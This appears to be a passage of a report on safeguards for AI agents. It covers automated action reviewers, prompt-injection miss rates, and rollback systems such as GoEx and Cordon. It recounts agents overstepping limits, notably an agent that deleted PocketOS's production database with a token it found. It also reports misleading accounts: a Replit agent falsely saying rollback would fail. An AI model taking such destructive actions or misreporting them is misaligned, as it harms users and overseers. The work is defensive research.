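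The zero result is also less precise than it would be with 720 independent attempts, because the ten attempts at each scenario are similar. If 4% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 72 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

The browser test in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 is better evidence, because it includes models that were easy to attack. These are the results with extended thinking:

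| Model | Attempts that succeeded, without safeguards → auto mode | Scenarios with a success, of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% → 0% | 9 → 0 |

For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced successful attempts from about 406 to one. The injection detector accounts for part of the drop. In Anthropic's separate coding test, the detector alone lowered the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, but against Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

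A defence that works against one group of attackers can still fail against a new method, as Nasr and colleagues showed with twelve other defences. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that in August a security researcher's targeted attack on auto mode succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

### The reviewers in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor each have a reviewer called Auto-review. Both tools depend more on sandboxes than Claude Code does, and their reviewers mainly handle what the sandbox can't.

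| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions except reads and project edits | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits | Calls that are neither on an approved list nor able to run in the sandbox |
| Extra evidence | Selected facts from the harness | Tool results and, rarely, its own read-only checks | Files that it opens itself |
| After denials | A person takes over after 3 in a row or 20 in total | The turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | The agent tries something else or asks the user |
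| Published miss rate for overreach | 17% | 9.7% | None |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and an automated reviewer handled the other 720, all of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer denied seven. The agent then found a safer route in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

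The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases and 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. When deletions and data tampering were included, its catch rate for injection cases fell to 90.2%, though OpenAI considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% because that figure came from real cases.

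Codex's reviewer can use tool results to check who owns a job, but those results can also contain injected text. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they write that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". They also don't expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

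Yang and colleagues found another weakness in Codex's reviewer, which rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. Even with the scope stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. It usually mentioned in its explanations that the effects were small or reversible, but a colleague whose files the agent had deleted might not accept that reasoning.

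According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex users can override a denial for one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer still checks that retry and can refuse it again.

Auto-review has been Cursor's recommended default since 29 May 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes* documentation, it uses a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Claude Haiku as a substitute. The model can read a script before judging a command that runs it.

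According to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor tested Auto-review on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of employees' sessions, along with invented dangerous cases. Cursor also ran the same case many times, because a verdict that changed between runs usually meant the instructions were unclear. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses, so these figures show that it is convenient but not how safe it is.

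If Cursor's agent still pursues an action after it is blocked, the user gets an approval prompt. The user then makes the final decision on the most doubtful actions, and may be as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

### Is a fallible reviewer good enough as a default?

Anthropic's case for the default is that, without auto mode, people approve nearly every prompt or turn the prompts off altogether. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skip the checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully. The August results suggest that few people review actions that carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

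Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he thinks a reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous commands does not solve the problem of injection. He also thinks Anthropic's results need more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. After the August attack, he endorsed the researcher's conclusion that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that attackers might target.

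Much of this disagreement depends on whether the concern is honest mistakes or deliberate attacks. An agent that makes honest mistakes doesn't look for the reviewer's weak points, so a reviewer that catches 89% of those mistakes prevents most of the harm. An attacker can keep searching for something the reviewer misses and then use it repeatedly, so the average miss rate is a poor guide to the attacker's chances of success.

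The verdict on a given action can also vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's reviewer in three rounds, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. A sandbox or permission rule can have flaws too, but it handles the same call the same way every time, so a developer who finds a gap can fix it and check that the fix holds.

The support agent has to work on the live database, outside any sandbox, so the company needs fixed rules for customer records. The company can use an automated reviewer for the commands that the agent runs while correcting the footer. Anthropic's guide recommends a similar division. For actions that must never run, it tells administrators to write deny rules in settings that users can't override. Claude Code applies those rules before the call reaches the reviewer.

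## Review after release, and undoing what was done

No combination of permission rules, sandboxes and reviewers stops every harmful action, so a company also needs to find and repair damage afterwards. It can do this only if the damage leaves a trace and somebody can still reverse it.

### What a reviewer can check

Once the support-ticket agent has finished with the bakery's ticket, the manager can check four things:

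| What to check | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The closing message | The agent's description of its work | Anything the agent left out or got wrong |
| The code change | Every line that differs in the repository | Commands that changed no files there |
| The action log | Each tool call and its result | What a program did after a command started it |
| The state of the system | The customer's record as it now stands | Anything the agent read, or sent elsewhere |

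The closing message is the least reliable of these. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined public records of multi-agent systems that had failed at their tasks. In 26 of one system's 58 runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

An agent can also be wrong about whether its damage is permanent. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted user Jason Lemkin's database and told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

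Some harms get past all four checks. Suppose an attacker has tampered with a test script in the company's repository. The agent corrects the footer and runs the tests. The script reads a database password, sends it to an outside server and then finishes normally. In its closing message, the agent truthfully reports that it corrected the footer. The code change is one word, the bakery's record is right, and the log contains the test command and a passing result. Only a record of file reads or network connections would reveal the theft, and by then the company could only change the password and look for signs that someone had used it.

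Even when the log contains a warning, someone has to act on it. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied closely, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. A language model annotated the runs, so these percentages are approximate.

### The case for judging results

*GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues for reviewing actions afterwards, because people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the action beforehand, especially when the action is a piece of code. A manager who can't read the code for an invoice template can still see whether the printed invoice is correct. The paper accepts that for something like an audit report, it may be better to check the process.

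Letting actions run unreviewed is risky, so their system, GoEx, relies on two safeguards: undo and damage confinement. Undo works differently for each kind of action:

- **Online services:** GoEx looks up the reverse of a call in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model writes a reverse call, and GoEx records whether it worked. Developers can also fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls they know to be reversible.
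- **Databases:** A model can write a reverse operation, which GoEx tests on a small mock database. Alternatively, GoEx can keep the change in an open transaction until the user accepts it. The database then guarantees that the change can be rolled back, but other users may have to wait.
- **Files:** GoEx offers the same choice, with the version-control program Git keeping the earlier versions. Git can't track files outside the project folder, so GoEx confines the agent to that folder.

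A call that reverses an earlier action needs the right arguments as well as the right name. Deleting a Slack message reverses sending it, but a delete call with the wrong arguments could remove several messages.

Damage confinement is for actions that cannot be undone. The user decides how much harm to tolerate and limits the agent's access accordingly, for instance by letting it read but not send email. GoEx also gives the agent credentials only for the services named in the request, so an agent told to send a Slack message gets no access to the user's bank.

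Patil and colleagues' main example shows the limits of these safeguards. A user asks an assistant to email their boss, and it sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. Nobody can undo that, and the only way to confine the damage is to withhold the permission to send that the task requires. The paper also doesn't test whether people judge results more accurately than proposed actions. The claim is plausible for a printed invoice but not for the stolen password, because that result gives a reviewer nothing to judge.

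Later systems, including the YoloFS filesystem described earlier, build on the idea of undo. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that saves the state before each destructive action so that it can roll the action back.

### Four classes of action

How much a later review can repair depends on what kind of action the agent took. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

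| Class | Meaning | Example | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing, so it is harmless to repeat | Reading a file | Reading the ticket |
| Reversible | A second action restores the exact earlier state | Creating a file, then deleting it | Changing an address, if the old one is on record |
| Compensable | No exact reverse exists, but a later action makes the outcome acceptable | Cancelling a booking for a fee | Correcting a mistaken email |
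| Irreversible | Nothing makes the outcome acceptable at a reasonable cost | Deleting unique data with no backup | Deleting the only copy of a customer's record |

Earlier sections called a sent email irreversible. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because a correction is sometimes good enough. Either description can be right, depending on what the email contained.

An action's class can also change with time. If the malicious ticket changes a customer's contact email, a clerk can restore the old address in seconds, but this achieves little once the attacker has reset the password and read the account. Idempotent actions can still be harmful. A single read of a password file may be enough to leak it, even though reading it again does no further harm.

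### Why a correction isn't an undo

If the agent emails the bakery's account history to a florist by mistake, it can send a second email asking the florist to delete the first. This can limit further harm, but it can't undo the disclosure. The florist may already have read or forwarded the history, and the company may still have to tell the bakery what happened.

Zhai and colleagues call an action reversible if another action can return the world exactly to its earlier state. A compensating action instead leads to a different state that the user is willing to accept. They prove that compensation always has a cost, although this follows directly from how they define compensating actions. A better model can't remove that cost once the agent has acted, so developers have to change the tools instead, for instance by postponing steps that can't be reversed.

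A company doesn't always have to undo a whole task when a user changes an instruction halfway through. Zhai and colleagues' algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. It reverses or compensates for everything done from that action onward, then resumes from the point just before it. In tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting again, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps.

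Restoring the agent is also different from undoing its actions. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account name back. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

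A restored agent may also repeat a payment it has already made. Payment software usually detects a repeated request by its identifier, but an agent writes a new request each time, so the identifiers may not match.

### Cordon: holding back effects until the end

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids much of this repair work by delaying an agent's effects until the task is finished. The system treats a whole task as one transaction, which either takes effect or is abandoned. In the paper's main example, a company asks an agent to find out why a service has failed and notify the engineers on duty. The application logs happen to contain an API key, a password that programs use.

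1. The agent reads the logs. Cordon sits between the agent and its tools, so it records the result as part of the task and notes that it contains a secret.
2. The agent summarises the failures. Cordon records that the summary came from the logs, and it keeps this link even if the key no longer appears word for word.
3. The agent writes a note on how to fix the fault. The note goes into shadow state, a separate version of the files. The agent can read the note back, but the real files haven't changed.
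4. The agent calls the tool that posts to Slack. Cordon puts the message in an outbox, along with its destination and a record of where its content came from.
5. Cordon validates the task as a whole. It traces a path from the logs through the summary to the Slack message and checks whether secret information may go to that channel.
6. If the task passes, Cordon commits it by copying the note to the real files and sending the message. If it fails, Cordon aborts the task, discarding the note and cancelling the message. It can also hold one action for a person to approve.

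Each tool call looks reasonable by itself, since the agent has to read logs and is supposed to notify the team. The danger appears only when Cordon connects them. Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction T as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Here Cₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at that moment. The external effects E must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to reverse the writes W and deletions D.

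The outbox lets a reviewer check finished work before it is released. The reviewer can read the actual note and message, as Patil and colleagues wanted, but a mistake doesn't have to be undone because nothing has been released yet. GoEx's open transactions already did this for databases, and a pull request does it for code. For the bakery's ticket, the manager could see the new address, the corrected footer and the reply together, and release all three at once.

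An agent can't leave a request in an outbox if it needs the answer before it can continue, as it might with a payment service. Cordon's guarantees cover only the tools it can intercept and whose effects it can observe. Its prototype keeps shadow copies of files, so the support company would have to build something similar for its customer database.

### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, including changes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and mass deletions. Without a defence, the harmful effect happened every time. Cordon intercepted all 45, while defences modelled on existing approaches, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and log monitors, stopped 14 before they took effect, detected five only afterwards and missed 26.

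In one task, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote logins. The change was hard to spot from the command itself, but Cordon could detect it in shadow state and block it. In another task, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed.

The perfect score calls for some caution because Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon looks for and built the versions of the competing defences themselves. An action can also count as intercepted when it is held for approval, so a manager who approves everything could still release the harm. When they measured speed with every request approved, the 45 tasks produced 45 requests and took an average of 31.4 seconds each, compared with 25.6 without Cordon. On samples of two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with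 Cordon as without it.

A separate test ran five failed tasks three times each and compared ways of restoring the files:

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median differences left | Runs that could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.2 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11.0 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.3 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.7 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding a clean-up command removed those files, but the combination still couldn't restore changed file permissions. The leftover files matter because many developers assume that Git can undo whatever a coding agent did.

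### How rare rollback is

Few other projects have studied recovery this closely. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27, or about 6%, offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the information became corrupted, or what resources it required.

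The survey searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so it probably didn't undercount that work by much within its field, though it doesn't cover all agent research. The 27 works include three different abilities: correcting the agent's stored information, unwinding a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues say the last is even rarer. Common benchmarks give developers little reason to build it, since they score whether an agent acted correctly, not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong action.

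### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on. The founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day.

The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that the company had created to manage web addresses but that also allowed deletions. One call removed the production volume, and according to Crane the whole thing took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules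 it had broken, but this didn't restore the data.

Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so they appeared to be gone too. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could find, which was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while people were arriving to collect their cars. Restoring the old copy also created new errors, because recent customers were missing from the database but the payment service was still billing them.

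By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's explanation, reported in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, was that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel, but that the company also keeps off-site backups in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. Abdelwahab doesn't state outright which copy Railway restored, but the off-site backups are the most likely source. PocketOS recovered its data from a copy that the agent's call hadn't destroyed and that only the provider could reach.

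Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API and to the deletion of backups.

The delay makes deletion reversible for only two days. That would have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. But a company might not notice for weeks that its support agent had deleted one bakery's record, so it would need either a longer delay or someone to check the deletions every day.

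## Comparing review before and after an action

If something had blocked the call that deleted PocketOS's database, nobody would have needed Railway's surviving copy. This is the simplest argument for reviewing actions before they run, and it is hard to dispute for deletions. It is less clear whether earlier review protects better in general, because most comparisons change more than the timing of the review.

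### Timing, evidence and the power to block

Reviews differ in when they happen, what the reviewer sees and whether the reviewer can stop the action. If a tool that blocks calls does better than a monitor that reads the previous day's logs, that result alone doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

The power to block an action makes a large difference by itself. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), customer-service agents had to open a ticket, offer an extension and offer a service credit before paying a refund. When this rule was only guidance, they paid the refund too early in 5, 9 or 18 of 30 trials, depending on how the system was organised. When software outside the model enforced the rule, they never paid too early in 60 trials.

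Showing a reviewer the proposed tool call instead of only the agent's text can make little difference. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own review tool on 400 scenarios with four models. Without review, 10.6% of runs ended in an unsafe tool call. The rate was 8.1% when the tool judged only the agent's text and 7.7% when it judged the proposed call, a difference that chance could easily explain. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewing the text worked better (2.4% against 6.8%). Both reviews came before execution, so the experiment doesn't compare review before and after an action.

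One incident in *APEX-Harm* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of review timing. A user told Claude Opus 5 to run a prepared helper file. Opus 5 sent the command to run the file and the command to inspect it in the same message. It then warned the user, but the helper had already downloaded and run a script from a remote server. Inspecting the file before sending the command to run it could have prevented this.

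No published study appears to vary only the timing of review while keeping the reviewer, its evidence and its powers the same. In such a study, researchers would show one reviewer the same set of calls, some before they ran and some after, and hide the results of those that had run. The reviewer could block calls that had not run and order the reversal of those that had, and the researchers would count the remaining harm. Until someone does this, the case for earlier review depends on arithmetic and on experiments that each test part of the claim.

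### A simple model of expected loss

The arithmetic needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that an action is harmful.
- L is the loss if nobody prevents or repairs the harm.
- m is the share of harmful actions that a pre-action reviewer misses.
- q is the share that a later reviewer detects.
- r is the share of the loss that the company can recover after detection.

Reviewing first leaves an expected loss of pLm. Reviewing later leaves pL(1 − qr), because the company recovers the share r only in the cases it detects. Reviewing first therefore saves

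pL(1 − qr) − pLm = pL(1 − m − qr),

which the company has to weigh against the cost of delay and false blocks.

The table is only an illustration, since q = 0.9 and the values of r are assumptions. The first value of m is the miss rate of Claude Code's auto mode on real overreach, and the second is the human testers' miss rate in Anthropic's experiment.

| Action | r | Saved by reviewing first, m = 0.17 | Saved by reviewing first, m = 0.864 |
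|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file under version control | 0.99 | −0.06pL | −0.76pL |
| Address change, found the next day | 0.70 | 0.20pL | −0.49pL |
| Deletion with no backup | 0 | 0.83pL | 0.14pL |

A negative figure means later review does better. For the file edit, later review does slightly better than the automated reviewer because the company can repair almost everything it finds. For the deletion, reviewing first avoids 83% of the expected loss, while later review avoids none of it. With the automated reviewer, reviewing first and reviewing later do equally well when r is about 0.92.

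Since r can't exceed 1, later review can do better only if q is greater than 1 − m, meaning that it catches more than the earlier reviewer would have. A company that rarely reads its logs therefore gains little from being able to undo actions. But if the earlier reviewer is tired and approves almost everything, the choice of reviewer matters more than the timing, and later review does better whenever the company can recover more than about 15% of the loss.

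Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is harmful and loses the company €10,000. Then pL is €10, and reviewing first saves €8.30 per deletion. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and each mistake wastes €20 of staff time, false blocks cost about €0.08 per deletion. For an address change with the same p but a loss of only €50, reviewing first saves €0.01, which is less than the false blocks cost.

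The rate of false blocks varies widely between reviewers. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two guards on calls that change something. Tool-Guard blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked and never permanently prevented an authorised action. PG-Checklist blocked 32.2%, and in 8.1% of harmless episodes it never approved the authorised call. Of those 101 episodes, 100 failed.

Blocking a tool call can also save time. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a checker that looks for calls based on things the model has invented and adds a median delay of 21.5 milliseconds. When it blocks one, the agent avoids the failed call and the turns it would have needed to recover.

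r is fixed in the model, but recovery usually gets harder as harm spreads, and undoing an action can itself cause harm. In an example from *Safe to Resume?* (2026), an agent removes malicious code from a repository and then scans the repository. If someone restores the files from before the clean-up but keeps the agent's memory of the scan, the agent may release the malicious version as verified. When harm leaves no trace, as with the stolen database password, q is close to zero.

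### Errors that give no sign

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) gives the most direct argument for checking before acting. If an agent replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file just after someone has added a line above them, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and the agent reports success. Althoubi calls this a silent failure. In a clean failure, the action doesn't take effect and the agent finds out, so it can try again.

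The study, from September, assumes no attacker, only an agent that makes mistakes. To count silent failures, Althoubi fixed the correct result of each test before running anything. One part used 640 edits to 224 Python files, with changes such as new indentation or extra lines made after the agent had supposedly read the file. The outcome depended on how the edit identified its place:

| The edit identifies its place by | Correct result after the file changed | Wrong result with no error |
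|---|---|---|
| Quoting the old code exactly | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoting it, with approximate matching | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Approximate matching was much less safe for edits that changed two places at once, and 39% of those edits went wrong silently. Althoubi's own tool refuses an edit unless one match is clearly better than any other. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed.

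The other part tested a checker on 9,930 shell commands, four-fifths of them invalid. The checker looked for broken syntax, programs that didn't exist and options the program didn't accept. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, or 7.0% when it abstained on one ambiguous kind of option. The check took a median of 2.55 milliseconds.

The 95.8% figure is weak evidence of harm prevented, because half of the invalid commands had broken syntax or named a missing program, and the shell would normally have rejected those itself. The edits are better evidence because nothing else would have stopped them. However, Althoubi didn't test whether a later reviewer would catch them. Althoubi argues that tests may not cover the damaged lines and that rollback starts only after someone notices an error, but a developer who reads the changed lines in a pull request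 might still notice the damage.

The checker also can't determine whether an action is a good idea. The malicious ticket's update contains a real customer's name and a valid address, so it would pass this kind of check.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that read the records of finished runs. The researchers planted wrong but correctly formatted calls in 374 runs. The monitor raised an alarm in 3.2% of them, compared with 3.5% of the same tasks without a planted error. Running it earlier wouldn't have helped, because it checked for failed calls and the planted calls had run normally.

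### Agents that undo correct work

An agent can also do damage by undoing a correct change that someone wrongly blames for a problem. Suppose the bakery writes a week later that its post has stopped arriving and that the new address must be wrong. The address is right and the post office is at fault, but the agent changes the address back.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents 365 tasks of this kind. In each, the agent starts with correct work and then receives a false accusation that doesn't propose a fix. The workspace contains evidence supporting the work, but the agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter. The safe response is to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

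To measure harm, Mao and colleagues replay a fixed set of later events on the state the agent leaves. In one task, the accusation concerns a website's security certificate, and the replay makes 60 secure connections. The harm in a run, h, is the share of events that fail. Realized over-correction harm is 100 times the average of h, and the over-correction rate is the percentage of runs in which h is above zero. They also score false confession from 0 to 100, according to how far the agent accepts the blame.

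Across 14 models in Claude Code, the over-correction rate ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Recognising the evidence didn't always stop a model from taking a harmful action. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed but still removed the working one, which cut off secure access to the site.

Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses:

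| Remedy | False confession | Average harm | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 34.4 | 41.9% |
| A written rule to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work | 16.3 | 11.4 | 13.2% |
| A gate that holds destructive calls until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 21.6 | 9.6 | 11.9% |
| The same gate, active only when the recent record shows signs of caving in | 17.1 | 8.9 | 10.8% |

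The two gates reduced average harm by 72% and 74%, while the written rule, which couldn't block anything, reduced it by 67%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent look for evidence. But a written rule is easier to lose than a gate, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw kept deleting emails.

These results compare gates with no gate, so they don't show that a later reviewer would have done worse. The study also didn't measure how often the gates would obstruct an agent when the accusation was true. The best result used warning signals from the benchmark itself, and a company would have to build its own detector.

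Gates cover only the actions their designers anticipated. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a gate reduced runs with a particular prohibited action from 21 of 24 to none. A check of the final state still found a security violation in four of the 24 gated runs, which is a reason to inspect results even after blocking the obvious action.

A check at the tool may also come too late to help much. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tests agents whose memory returned a withdrawn policy. Filtering out the policy before the agent read it reduced dangerous tool calls to 2.2%. A guard at the tool did no better than no defence, within the margin of error.

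### Checking a plan or checking each step

A pre-action reviewer can check the agent's whole plan or each step as it comes. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off. Reviewing the plan can stop a harmful sequence before its first step, but it requires a complete plan. Reviewing each step works for agents that decide as they go, but the reviewer can't judge steps the agent hasn't yet chosen.

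In *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a small model called Safiron to review plans. It labels a plan harmless or risky, names the type of risk and explains the label. Their test set contained 1,001 harmless plans and 671 plans into which a model had inserted a risk.

Safiron caught 97.3% of the risky plans and classified 94.9% of all plans correctly. GPT-5 caught 99.0% but classified only 42.5% correctly. These figures imply that GPT-5 flagged about 95% of the harmless plans and Safiron about 7%. The comparison favours Safiron, because its training data used the same four methods of inserting risks as the test plans. The other models are also old now. Huang and colleagues didn't compare reviewing plans with reviewing actions afterwards.

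In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model, TS-Guard, to judge single steps from the user's request, the history and the proposed call. On records from AgentDojo, it caught 89% of unsafe steps. Safiron, which was trained to judge plans, caught 56%, so its skill didn't carry over well to judging single steps.

ToolSafe also tests what should happen after the reviewer objects. Mou and colleagues used TS-Guard in one system that aborts the run and in another that explains the problem to the agent and lets it continue. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the results were:

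| Response to an unsafe call | Attack success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Abort the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Explain and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

The system that aborts also filtered the incoming text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explaining the objection. Still, agents completed twice as many tasks when the objection was explained, with almost the same protection. In a test on ASB with a smaller agent, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time when the agent received TS-Guard's full analysis and 26.0% when it received only the safety rating.

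Feedback can also mislead an agent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes cases in which a model forecast no risk from a proposed action and the agent went ahead with it. In one, the agent repeated a filing it had already prepared.

The support agent must read the ticket before it can plan, and by then an attacker's note may have influenced it. The company therefore needs to check each call, even if it also reviews plans.

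### What later review does better

The best reason to review an action afterwards, and the one behind GoEx, is that results provide fuller evidence than a proposed action. But some of that evidence can be obtained earlier. Cordon does this with its outbox, and *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that pauses a running command at each system call so that a model can judge the actual file operation before the kernel carries it out. Other evidence, such as a customer's reaction to an email, is available only afterwards.

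Later review also avoids delay. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) argues that checking every call would make an agent noticeably slower, and recommends one check just before the final reply. That check can withhold the reply, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Fixed rules run in milliseconds, so the company can apply them to every call and use slower reviewers only for actions it can't undo.

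Developers seem to prefer reviewing an agent's work afterward. The interview study *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they rarely watched an agent's log as it worked and relied on checking its output. This finding is a good reason not to count live monitoring as a safeguard, but a preference for later review doesn't make irreversible actions any safer.

Review after the action can also reveal patterns across many actions. One change of postal address is ordinary, but 30 customers moving to the same flat in a week suggests fraud. A pre-action rule can block the fourth change to the same address, but only once someone has thought to count them. Companies discover the need for such rules through later review, so the first few victims may be unavoidable.

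Pre-action review cannot catch some omissions. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) deals with agents that take only safe actions but leave a duty undone. If the support agent changes the bakery's address but never corrects the footer, there is no tool call for a reviewer to block. The nearest remedy is a check before the agent reports that it has finished. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow with one review before the agent carries out a plan and others before it reports, for example when a tool has failed or the session has included ten or more tool calls.

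### Routing the support agent's actions

The company can use the model to choose a reviewer for each action. It should spend more on checking an action beforehand when less of the possible damage could be repaired afterward.

| Action | Permission | Sandbox | Reviewer | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | The ticket's account only | None, since the database is live | Fixed rule before | None; the log shows what the agent read |
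| Change a postal address | Once, for the ticket's account | None | Fixed rule before; clerk later the same day | Restore the stored old address |
| Change a contact email or payment details | Ask, for the ticket's account only | None | Manager before, once the customer confirms through a contact already on file | Restore the old value, which won't undo a theft |
| Edit the invoice template and run tests | Template files only | No live database, passwords or open network | Automated reviewer for commands that need to leave the sandbox | Version control |
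| Push code and open a pull request | A new branch only | A proxy outside it holds the real credential | Fixed rule before the push; developer before merging | Delete the branch |
| Send the reply | One message, to the account's address as it stood before the ticket | None | Fixed rule on the recipient; automated reviewer on the text | None; a second email can correct it |
| Delete a customer | Deny | None | None needed | A backup the agent can't reach, in case the rule fails |

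The postal address needs a check both before and after the agent changes it. Beforehand, a fixed rule can easily confirm whose record it is. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) uses the same kind of rule in a customer-service benchmark, where the tool for cancelling a ticket first checks that the ticket belongs to the user. But the rule can't detect a mistyped house number, so the clerk should check the new address before the invoices print that night.

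An automated reviewer checks the reply before it is sent, because nobody can take it back afterward and a rule about who can receive it doesn't cover what it says. The reviewer sends the manager any draft that promises a refund. The draft may contain the attacker's words, so the reviewer could also be fooled. The limit on reading records is still the main protection against leaks.

Automatic tests that start when the agent pushes a branch have to run without passwords, because they run before the developer's review.

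### Layers that fail together

The table gives several actions two layers of protection. If two reviewers each miss 17% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3%. If they always miss the same actions, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 17%. In general, the chance that both miss is

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where φ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical when the miss rates are equal.

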